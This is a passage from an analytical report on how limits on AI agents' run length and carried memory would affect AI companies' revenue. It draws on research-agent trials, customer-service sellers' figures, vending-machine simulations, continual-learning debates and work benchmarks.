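Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of a single long research effort in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The questions were how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for.

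An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. Each agent had $3,000 of API credit, additional compute credit, and access to the web. The original plan allowed 120 hours, and Kirgis and colleagues later added 24. The agents could start subagents, keep a research log, and send drafts to AI reviewers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

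The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. Before the results came in, nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors' but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers.

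More time did little to help, because the most damaging decisions came early. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, yet they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The personas agent spent nine of its extra 24 hours testing a new method, which failed. The other agent's final draft still received a "Weak Reject" from the reviewer.

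Neither agent used half of its API credit. The personas agent spent a little over $1,000 and the other about $1,200, or roughly $170 to $200 a day. At that rate, an agent running all year would bring in around $60,000 to $75,000, and one day of its work would cost as much as 70 to 80 of the reports in the earlier example. If agents could do this research well, even a modest number of customers could bring in substantial revenue. But few customers are likely to keep paying $1,000 or more for papers that experts reject.

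Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause them. A more serious limitation is that both companies have since released stronger models. METR's tests of newer models, described earlier, suggest that judgment is still a weakness but is improving.

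An eight-hour cap might even have improved these projects. It would have required a hand-off with 112 of the 120 hours left, just after the personas agent had settled on its approach. A researcher reviewing the work then could have told the agent to test the other ideas properly. Customers can schedule such a check without a law, and the check will be worth less if future agents make better early decisions.

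### What each cap would remove

How much a cap on run length affects research depends on whether an agent has to keep working or a later agent only needs to know what happened. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that AI systems will have to reason over days to months, because biological tests are slow and each gives only part of an answer. One agent need not run the whole time, because it has little to do while cells grow in a dish. It can stop when the experiment begins, and another can read the result and continue. Similarly, the nine-hour computing test in the personas project could have kept running after an eight-hour limit had stopped the agent.

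An agent that starts without memory still needs a good record of earlier work. Zitnik describes a system in which AI maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. In *AutoScientists*, a Harvard system with no central planner, agents form teams around promising ideas and record both failures and successes so that others don't repeat the same experiments over the following hours or days. People could read both kinds of record, so a state cap that banned only private memories and changes to the weights would probably allow them.

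| Research work | Eight-hour time cap | Only readable notes and files may pass | Only finished work may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cited report | No effect | At most, lost user preferences | Almost no effect |
| Monthly reports on one topic | No effect | Almost no effect | Repeated reading of rejected sources |
| Database search by many agents | Probably little effect | Little effect | Agents can't pass on leads |
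| Open-ended research over days | Regular hand-offs | Depends on the quality of the notes | Logs and partial results lost |
| Laboratory research over months | Little effect during experiments | Records allowed, learning in the weights banned | Records of failed experiments lost |

The strictest state cap would do the most damage. In the enzyme search, one agent saw something worth checking and sent a second agent to look, and the second passed on a lead before either had finished anything. Under this cap, a person would have to approve and relay each lead, or one agent would have to do both jobs. Customers would then have a reason to use longer runs, although a regulator worried about unified agents would want shorter ones.

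Losing continual learning could also significantly hurt laboratory research. Zitnik says agents need to learn over time from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Written records can carry some of those lessons, but if the rest require changing a model's weights after each experiment, even the mildest state cap would prevent agents from learning them. That would reduce what companies could earn from laboratory research in future, but it would not affect today's deep research products, which already start each run without lessons from earlier ones.

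## Separating short service conversations from long operations work

Companies also sell agents for daily business operations, such as answering customers, approving invoices and keeping shelves stocked. This work never stops, but most of the agents that businesses buy seem to work in short stretches rather than run for months. A call centre, for example, can stay open all year while each call takes a few minutes.

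### Conversations, cases and processes

Suppose an airline uses agents to handle refunds. One agent chats with a passenger about a cancelled flight, and its run ends when the passenger leaves. Another handles the claim. It checks the booking, asks for a receipt and stops. When the receipt arrives three days later, the airline's software starts a new agent, which reads the claim file and approves the payment. The claim was open for three days, but agents worked on it for perhaps five minutes. The airline might also want an agent to manage refunds as a whole. That agent would watch the daily totals, change the approval rules and notice after a month that one of the changes was a mistake.

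| Work | When a run can end | What the next run needs | Effect of an eight-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a customer | When the customer leaves | At most, a record of the conversation | None |
| One case, such as a claim or invoice | When the agent decides or has to wait | The case file | Almost none |
| A process managed for weeks | At no obvious point | Past decisions and their results | Regular hand-offs |

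Only long operations work seems to need a unified long-horizon agent. Cases rarely need one, because businesses already keep files that let one employee take over from another, and an agent can use the same files.

### What the main sellers earn

The main sellers publish totals that don't separate short service conversations from long operations work, and the totals measure different things. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating charges, while annual contract value is what customers have agreed to pay per year.

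| Seller | Main use | Latest figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | Sales and customer service | Over $1.5bn, July 2026 | ARR, including other AI products |
| ServiceNow | IT support and internal operations | $1.7bn, end of 2026 | Target for annual contract value |
| Sierra | Customer service | Over $400m, November 2026 | ARR |
| Decagon | Customer service | Over $100m, August 2026 | Annualised revenue |

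The figures from Salesforce (2026), ServiceNow (2026), Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) and Newcomer's *Decagon Hit $100 Million Betting Against Forward Deployed Engineers* add up to about $3.7 billion, less than 5% of Anthropic's estimated run rate of $80 billion in October. This total is rough because nearly half of it is a target and it leaves out companies that build their own service agents.

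AI companies receive only part of this money. If the four sellers spent a quarter of it on models (an illustrative share), AI companies would earn about $0.9 billion a year from them.

Agentforce has grown quickly, but it is unclear by how much. Salesforce (2025) put its ARR at just over half a billion dollars at the end of October 2025, roughly triple the figure nine months earlier. But in the last quarter of that period, Salesforce began including its other AI products in the total, such as Slackbot, the assistant in its workplace chat app.

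Companies that install Salesforce products for customers had seen less of this growth. ChannelNews' *Salesforce accélère avec Agentforce mais les partenaires attendent encore les retombées* describes a survey of these partners by the investment bank TD Cowen. A third had noticed much more interest in Agentforce, including trials and first purchases, but none yet thought it was driving orders. Fifty-six percent expected sales to pick up once projects had matured. The survey suggests that many deployments are still small. It doesn't contradict Salesforce's revenue figures, because the company may be selling directly to customers who don't need a partner.

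ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, acknowledged in October that AI products had yet to speed up the company's overall revenue growth, but expected them to do so as deployments mature in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026).

### Charging by outcome, seat or amount of work

Sierra charges for outcomes instead of usage or tokens. Its examples include a resolved problem, an approved loan, a paid insurance claim and a subscriber who decides not to cancel. Customers therefore have no reason to care how long the agent runs, and Sierra has good reason to keep runs short because it pays for the models.

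Salesforce charges for agents in two ways, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, an automated summary of the company's call with investors. Some subscriptions include a certain amount of work by personal agents that act for one employee, and customers who need more can upgrade. When an agent works for the whole organisation, Salesforce charges in prepaid units called Flex Credits. Customers used nearly 150% more of these credits in the quarter to October than in the quarter before.

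ServiceNow sells annual contracts and describes its business model as a hybrid. Its customers used more than 13 times as much agentic AI in the first nine months of 2026 as a year earlier. ServiceNow's contract value target rose by 70% during 2026, so usage and revenue can grow at very different rates.

Salesforce also counts "Agentic Work Units", and its agents completed 3.2 billion of them in the quarter to July. Dividing a quarter of the $1.5 billion ARR by this number gives about 12 cents per unit, while the hundred-step bug fix in the billing section cost $3.98 in tokens alone. A single long run could include many work units, so the low price doesn't prove that runs are short, but it does mean that Agentforce earns its money from billions of small pieces of work. The count reached 7.2 billion in the next quarter, but by then Salesforce (2026) had added the agents of Fin and Qualified,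 two companies it had bought.

A time cap would hardly change revenue under any of these methods as long as the agent still finished the job. With outcome pricing, handing off a claim partway through would slightly raise the seller's costs but leave the customer's bill the same. The seller would lose revenue only if the cap led to fewer resolved problems.

### How many steps agents take

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on how long business agents work unattended. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of people who build them. Of the survey's 306 valid responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot with real users. These systems covered 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

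Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% gave a limit of ten or fewer, and 47% gave fewer than five. Ten steps at 20 seconds each take a little over three minutes and would cost about 22 cents on Opus 5.5, assuming the same step size as in the bug fix. An AI company would need about 4.6 billion such runs to earn $1 billion.

The short runs are mostly a deliberate choice. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. Another suggests repairs to computer systems, but engineers carry them out. The teams chose predictable agents over more capable ones because reliability was their biggest problem. Only one team let its agent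 explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

Users' patience doesn't seem to be the constraint. About two-thirds of respondents to a question on speed could wait minutes or longer for a response. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could let their agents work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Software can spend eight hours on an overnight batch without a single long run, because each request is separate.

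The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to revenue. With only 60 answers, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points in either direction. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A system with fifty users counts as much as one with a million. The number of steps also doesn't show how long a system runs, because a single step might start an analysis that takes hours.

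The answers are also from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If unreliable models were the main reason for the step limits, teams have probably raised those limits since. Pan and colleagues think human checks may remain anyway, as a deliberate design choice. Customer service conversations will probably stay short in either case. A better model may resolve a billing complaint that an older one would have passed to a person, but doing so shouldn't take eight hours.

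ServiceNow's customers report success in similar terms. Thrive, which manages IT for smaller businesses, uses ServiceNow's AI agents and now resolves 73% of issues at first contact. The Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, uses ServiceNow's customer software and resolves 89% of fans' inquiries at first contact. These figures include work by people as well as agents, but both customers are paying to resolve requests quickly.

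### Memory between conversations

Service companies may have more to lose from a state cap. In March 2026, Decagon introduced a memory feature that lets a customer return to a problem days later without explaining it again. The agent also stores conversational context, signs of the customer's mood, patterns in their behaviour and details such as a preferred size. If the feature stores this as text that staff can read, a cap that allows readable notes would probably permit it. A cap that let only finished work carry over would force the customer to explain the problem again, unless the company treated the transcript as finished work.

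Sellers also try to improve their agents from experience. Sierra's Ghostwriter, an AI system that builds and tests agents, reviews past conversations and suggests new experiments. If the lessons end up in written instructions, most state caps would allow this too. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, claims that the company's "Salesforce Intelligence" learns from every interaction with an agent. Even the mildest state cap might affect that, depending on whether the lessons change model weights or only the data that agents look up.

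Remembering a customer between conversations does not make an agent long-running. An agent that remembers a customer for five years may spend less than an hour in total working for them. A regulator worried about AI systems having lasting selves could still object to the memory, but would then have to restrict a feature that makes ordinary customer service less annoying.

### Running a simulated business for months

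Evidence on agents that manage a process for months is harder to find, so researchers have built simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent one vending machine to run. The agent could write emails, search for products, and check its stock and money. It had to instruct a second agent to do the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. Each action moved simulated time forward, and the agent could choose to wait for the next day. A second edition extended the test to a simulated year and included a version in which several agents compete.

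*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a considerably larger job. One agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, homes, offices and other sites for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It chooses the stock and sets prices. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Products expire, and selling an expired one brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. Shi and colleagues based customer demand on six months of real sales from 99 machines, but they had to assume how customers respond to prices.

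They compared five models with a simple program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly and tries small price changes. Each model had three attempts. The costs below are approximate because they come from dividing asset growth by the reported growth per dollar of API spending.

| Operator | Final assets, thousand yuan | Tool calls | Approximate API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
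| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 3,950 | $241 |
| Simple program | 211 | 1,624 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 670 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 2,118 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1,013 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 517 | $27 |

Every attempt made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three attempts. Three of the other models are comparatively cheap, and stronger ones might have done better. The comparison still suggests that much of what an operator needs to know about the past is in the sales records, where a program or a newly started agent can find it.

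In 13 of the 15 attempts, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Seasonal demand may explain some of the slowdown, so Shi and colleagues don't conclude that the agents got worse. But they found that improvements in one part of the business often failed to increase overall growth. DeepSeek's model, for instance, earned more gross profit later but spent most of the gain on storage and visits.

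The agents' management mistakes included ordering stock they didn't need and restocking machines too often. In one attempt, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. The bundle included products that had sold nothing during that time, and the agent ordered 80 more units of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model sent someone to a campus machine on two consecutive days, the second time to add four items, although the machine had earned only 5 yuan of gross profit between the visits.

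The most interesting failure for a state cap is one the agent repeated. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. The simulator rejected the orders, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it tried the same four orders, failed again and fixed the problem the same way. The agent had its conversation history and a notebook for lasting observations, but neither stopped it from repeating the mistake. Carried state is less useful if the agent doesn't use it, although we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

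Because the history continues from one simulated day to the next, each attempt counts as a single six-month run under the definition used for a cap. But GPT-6.1 Sol made only about 22 tool calls a day, which would take less than half an hour even at a minute each. A company under a time cap could stop the agent each evening and start another in the morning with the notebook and the latest sales report. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether this would work as well as a continuous run.

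The revenue is also small. At $241 for six months, the most expensive operator would bring in about $490 a year, so an AI company would need about two million such networks to earn $1 billion. Token prices may understate what a customer would pay, though. GPT-6.1 Sol finished about 98,000 yuan ahead of the simple program, or roughly $14,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. If agents can produce similar gains in real businesses, a seller that charged a tenth of the gain would earn $1,400 in six months, nearly six times the token cost.

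### What customers have gained so far

Cabot Wealth found the customer cases in Anthropic's prospectus weak outside a few fields, and the gains in them vary widely. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb cut the time to answer a question from real-world medical evidence from two months to five minutes. Salesforce's effective output per developer rose by 151% in a year with Claude Code. Other customers gained much less. PayPal saved each sales employee an average of 45 minutes a week, and the International Rescue Committee saved about an hour and a half per user in a 300-person pilot. Legora, which sells AI software to law firms, saved lawyers 4.3 hours of non-billable work a week.

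Cabot Wealth's criticism seems fair for the PayPal case, where the saving is about 2% of a forty-hour week, but too harsh for the lawyers, who save more than 10%. Even small time savings can justify current spending. At $75 a month, the upper end of what the average non-coding user on Claude Enterprise spends, saving an hour and a half a week costs about $11 per hour saved. But time savings on this scale can't justify prices close to a salary.

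Anthropic also reported a sevenfold return on investment at a broadband provider it serves jointly with the consulting firm Accenture. Cabot Wealth points out that Accenture has since capped its own spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, though staff can exceed the cap by charging the cost to a particular internal budget.

The most dramatic result outside software came from getting an answer in five minutes. Someone may have spent weeks preparing the data first, but the employee who asks the question values the quick answer. The case therefore supports high revenue from AI in drug research, but not from long autonomous runs.

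Anthropic is also betting on more autonomous office work. It uses the term "Virtual Collaborators" for AI systems that work alongside people on complex, multi-step tasks. According to Rijo, the prospectus claims that people adopted Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Cowork can read files, move between applications and carry out a whole business task. Most such tasks, like preparing a monthly sales report, should still take minutes or hours.

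### How much of this revenue needs long runs

No seller publishes the share of its revenue that comes from runs longer than eight hours, but we can make a generous upper estimate. If Sierra and Decagon earn nothing from such runs, Agentforce earns a tenth of its revenue from them, and ServiceNow earns a quarter of its contract value from them, they bring in about $0.6 billion, or 16% of the four sellers' total. Nothing in the survey or customer cases suggests the share is this high today, and it seems much more likely to be below 5%.

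ServiceNow's new agent, Arc, which the company calls a "personal long-running AI agent" that can take on everyday work independently, is a reason to expect some increase in the share. But an employee might keep the same agent, with its memory, for years and give it several jobs a day, each of which could still be short. For the share to rise much higher, companies would have to let agents manage whole processes unsupervised for days. So far, only one of the five models that Shi and colleagues tested would have been a better choice for this than a simple program.

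## Judging the claim that agents will replace whole remote workers

The largest projections of AI revenue assume that agents will take over whole jobs, so that customers pay for them from their wage budgets instead of their software budgets. A good employee stays for years and keeps learning, so it seems that an agent doing the same job would have to persist too. If so, a horizon cap threatens the most valuable part of the future market.

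### The drop-in remote worker

The best-known version of this claim is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's (2024) essay series "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected chatbots to develop into something like "drop-in remote worker replacements", and thought this was plausible by 2027. Such an agent would join a company, learn the job and work like a colleague, and the company wouldn't have to redesign the job around it.

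The argument has three premises. The first is that models will keep getting more computing power and using it better. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute roughly triples each year and that better algorithms add a similar gain, so "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, or ten-thousand-fold in four years. The second premise is that this growth will keep producing more capable models. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size. The third is "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools, long-term memory and more time to think.

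Of more compute, better algorithms and long-term memory, only long-term memory has much to do with persistence. The other two would also improve an agent that remembers nothing from earlier jobs.

The thesis supports very high revenue estimates because wages are much larger than software budgets. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says employers pay people more than $50 trillion. One percent of that is $500 billion, more than OpenAI expects to earn in 2030. An agent that replaced an $80,000 employee at half the salary would bring in at least 20 times what many technically advanced companies now spend on AI per employee.

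But a company that saves a salary won't necessarily pay most of it to an AI company. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, an agent that did one 100-step run an hour for 2,000 hours a year would cost about $8,000. If several companies sell models of similar quality, competition should push the price towards that figure and away from $80,000. The AI companies would recover some of the difference because agents can also work at night and customers usually buy more when prices fall.

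Starting from all wages may also be a mistake. In *GDPx*, a SemiAnalysis report on a new test of AI models, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves. A later update, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), adds that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks.

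### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the memory premise hides most of the difficulty. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. A language model begins every session with the same abilities. Users can write it better instructions, but he compares this to trying to teach the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and giving the next one longer notes, a method that would not teach any beginner to play.

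His evidence comes from more than a hundred hours of building tools for his podcast. He rated the models about five out of ten at tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays, which are all short, text-only tasks. Within a session, the models' suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but this improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve it either. Claude Code often reversed an optimisation it had reached with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

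Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, from December 2025, he expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

Miessler replies in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that these limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the tools. Underuse may explain some of the poor results, but it's hard to see how better-organised files would teach a model everything an editor learns about an audience in six months.

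Patel also argues from the gap between wages and AI revenue. Employers hire people all the time, even though it is a lot of trouble. An AI worker should be much easier to take on, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that already worked well. If companies still prefer people, Patel thinks the models must be less capable than their supporters claim. He calls the usual explanation, that new technology takes time to spread, "cope".

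This seems right about direction but not very informative about size. Anthropic's estimated run rate of $80 billion is 0.16% of $50 trillion. If agents cost a tenth of the wages they replace, as in the $8,000 example, that revenue would correspond to 1.6% of paid work. Most of Anthropic's revenue presumably comes from helping employees rather than replacing them, so its agents must have taken over a much smaller share of jobs. But we can't tell from the revenue gap alone how much of it is due to missing skills, low prices or slow adoption.

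### Amodei's replies

Dario Amodei replied that models may not need to learn on the job as people do. A new engineer might take six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He said customers rarely complain about Claude Code's lack of experience at their company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work, which many jobs don't have.

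Amodei thinks the same approach can go much further. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, and he describes learning within that context as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. He expects this, combined with the broad knowledge models get from training, to be enough for trillions of dollars of revenue. He also sees a good chance that Anthropic or others will solve continual learning within a year or two, but doesn't think most of the revenue depends on it.

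Amodei imagines an agent doing the job of Patel's video editor. It would watch earlier interviews, study the history of edits, read the audience's comments and ask the staff questions, gaining six months of experience from records instead of on the job. In February he guessed there was about an even chance that this was one to three years away.

His other reply is that adoption is fast but not instant. In a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve a new tool, and executives have to explain to managers why it is worth the money and how thousands of developers will start using it. He thinks the trillions in revenue could take another year or two to arrive after AI reaches the level he expects, and perhaps as many as five. He also agreed with Patel that current models are not yet capable enough to count as general AI, so slow adoption is only part of his explanation.

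Newer data is consistent with both explanations. Weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, according to OpenAI research summarised by Newsroom America. OpenAI linked better benchmark results to faster growth in use, which suggests that limited capability had been holding customers back. Technical departments led the growth, which could be because models are better at technical work or because technical staff adopt new tools sooner. Amodei and OpenAI both have an obvious interest in the view that revenue is coming.

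### Four ways to learn a job

An agent could learn a particular job in at least four ways, which differ in what they preserve and in how a cap would affect them.

| Method | What the agent learns | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | Facts and rules that someone wrote down | Unwritten reasons, feel for the work | Keeping notes accurate and finding the right one |
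| Longer context | Anything in the text, including corrections | Everything, when the session ends | Rereading the text at every step |
| Periodic retraining | Patterns that recur across many examples | Rare details and sometimes older skills | Collecting data, training and testing |
| Weight updates during use | In principle, a lesson from each attempt | Possibly older skills, as with retraining | Training and checking a separate model for each job |

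Notes are by far the cheapest option. On Opus 5.5, an agent can cache 10,000 tokens of notes for 5 cents and reread them at each of 100 steps for another 20 cents in total. At one such run an hour, notes cost about $500 for a working year. With a larger collection, the agent searches for the notes it needs instead of reading them all.

The limits of notes are harder to estimate. Someone has to recognise that a fact is worth recording, and the next agent has to find it and act on it. In the vending-machine simulation described earlier, one agent repeated a restocking mistake within five days despite having a notebook. GDPx includes a harder test of retrieval, in which models work through about 2,000 files from a fictional private-equity deal. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law when the test came out in November, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The score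 also depends on what models do with the facts, so we can't attribute all of these failures to retrieval, but they do suggest that writing everything down isn't enough.

A longer context preserves more detail, including the exact wording of a correction and the attempt that led to it. But agents fill a context much faster than people read. At 2,000 tokens a step and 100 steps an hour, an agent uses a million tokens in five hours, while Amodei puts the same amount at "days or weeks" of human reading. Rereading that full context costs 20 cents a step, or $20 an hour. A complete record of 1,000 working hours, about six months, would take 200 million tokens, and rereading it would cost $40 a step.

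Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. Companies have to train models on longer texts, and their chips have to hold the model's internal record of everything it has read. He says quality can drop when a company serves a model at a longer length than it was trained on. Even if prices fell a hundredfold, an agent with six months of context would cost 40 cents a step, ten times as much as the average step of the hundred-step run. Customers would probably pay for that only if summaries of the context lost something valuable.

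Retraining stores lessons in the model's weights, so the agent doesn't have to reread them. AI companies already do this for general skills by building practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel objects in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't need special training for every piece of software they might use. He argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job.

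A company could also retrain a model on its own work. In a reply below the first Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes companies updating models weekly and later daily, increasingly with data from real jobs. He puts the chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028 at 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that simple retraining with some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results, would probably already solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody has yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

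Updating the weights during use would come closest to how people learn, because an agent would try something, judge how it went and change immediately. Greenblatt believes current methods could do this in principle, but that models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once they are training to satisfy that judgment, and learn less from each example. He expects both abilities to improve gradually. He also doubts that learning is the main obstacle in most jobs, because agents often fail by getting confused long before experience would help.

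Start-ups are working on this approach. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, the founders of Engram describe models that are "always training". Co-founder Jessy Lin says the bottleneck is now understanding new and changing contexts, not raw intelligence. Engram sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Public results from real jobs are scarce for all four methods, particularly this one.

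Most state caps would allow readable notes, but even the mildest would ban weight updates during use. Regulation would restrict long contexts more than notes, because a time cap would end the session and a state cap might forbid passing on the whole transcript. Retraining is harder to regulate, because a rule would need to separate what looks like an ordinary product release, such as a new model trained every few months on data from thousands of customers, from what looks like continual learning, such as a model retrained every night on a single agent's work.

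### Tests on paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took freelancers 29 hours.

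An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work without asking questions. For example, one brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone, and realistic images of it in two kinds of gold. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed to standard |
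|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest is from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). In November the second-best model, Opus 5.5, completed only 21.3%, so the top score depends heavily on one expensive model. The Center says the best score is doubling every three months, but it can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%.

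Some of the improvement comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour and lacked much of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also revised its work after a second agent criticised it. But these changes can't explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software.

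At these prices, agents aren't clearly cheaper than freelancers. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit and used all of it, a client who paid for every attempt would spend $363 for each acceptable result. That is below the average project price of about $600 but above the median of $200. Many attempts must cost less than the limit, but the client also has to find the bad ones, which can take effort. The Center found that one attractive bathroom image from GPT-5.5 came from an image generator and didn't match the agent's 3D model. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

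The Center also found that the models' success rate didn't fall on projects that take people longer, unlike in METR's software tasks. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but needed only minutes for some jobs that take people hours. An eight-hour cap would have stopped any agent that used most of its 24 hours, but the published results don't show how many did.

The index leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that last for months, and its projects lean towards work that judges can assess by looking or listening. Agents also start every project without having worked for the client before, so the index is a poor test of Patel's objection. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could learn an employer's preferences. But the index is good evidence about revenue from work that doesn't require such learning. An agent with no memory of the customer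 can now do about two-fifths of these paid projects to a professional standard.

OpenAI's GDPval covers more typical office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and take professionals about seven hours on average. They include preparing a customer's quote for medical equipment and writing a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the result with a professional's work, but aren't asked to reconstruct how it was produced. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professional in 74% of comparisons. OpenAI has since developed an internal successor with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the previous Astra, according to IBTimes UK.

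GDPval runs are short. In its own version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. At 20 seconds a turn, those runs would take 8 and 20 minutes. If each step were the same size as in the bug fix, a 60-step task on Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.90, though it would take a professional most of a day. At this price, Anthropic would have to sell over 500 million such tasks to bring in $1 billion.

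The high score probably overstates how well agents would do at the actual job. Every task comes with the necessary information, while an employee has to work out what is relevant and ask colleagues about the rest. Small differences between models' scores also mean little, because human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of GDPval tasks, according to SemiAnalysis's criticism as reported by Under30CEO.

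Agents have done worse when they have to find what they need themselves. APEX-Agents gives them two-hour tasks from banking, consulting and law, along with folders full of duplicate and irrelevant files, and the best model scored 30% in February. GDPx has 206 tasks with a default time limit of eight hours, and the best score when it was released was 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GDPval's, because the tests use different tasks and standards.

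The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index. A draft that earns two-thirds of the marks won't replace an employee, but it can still save the employee time, and an AI company can charge for that.

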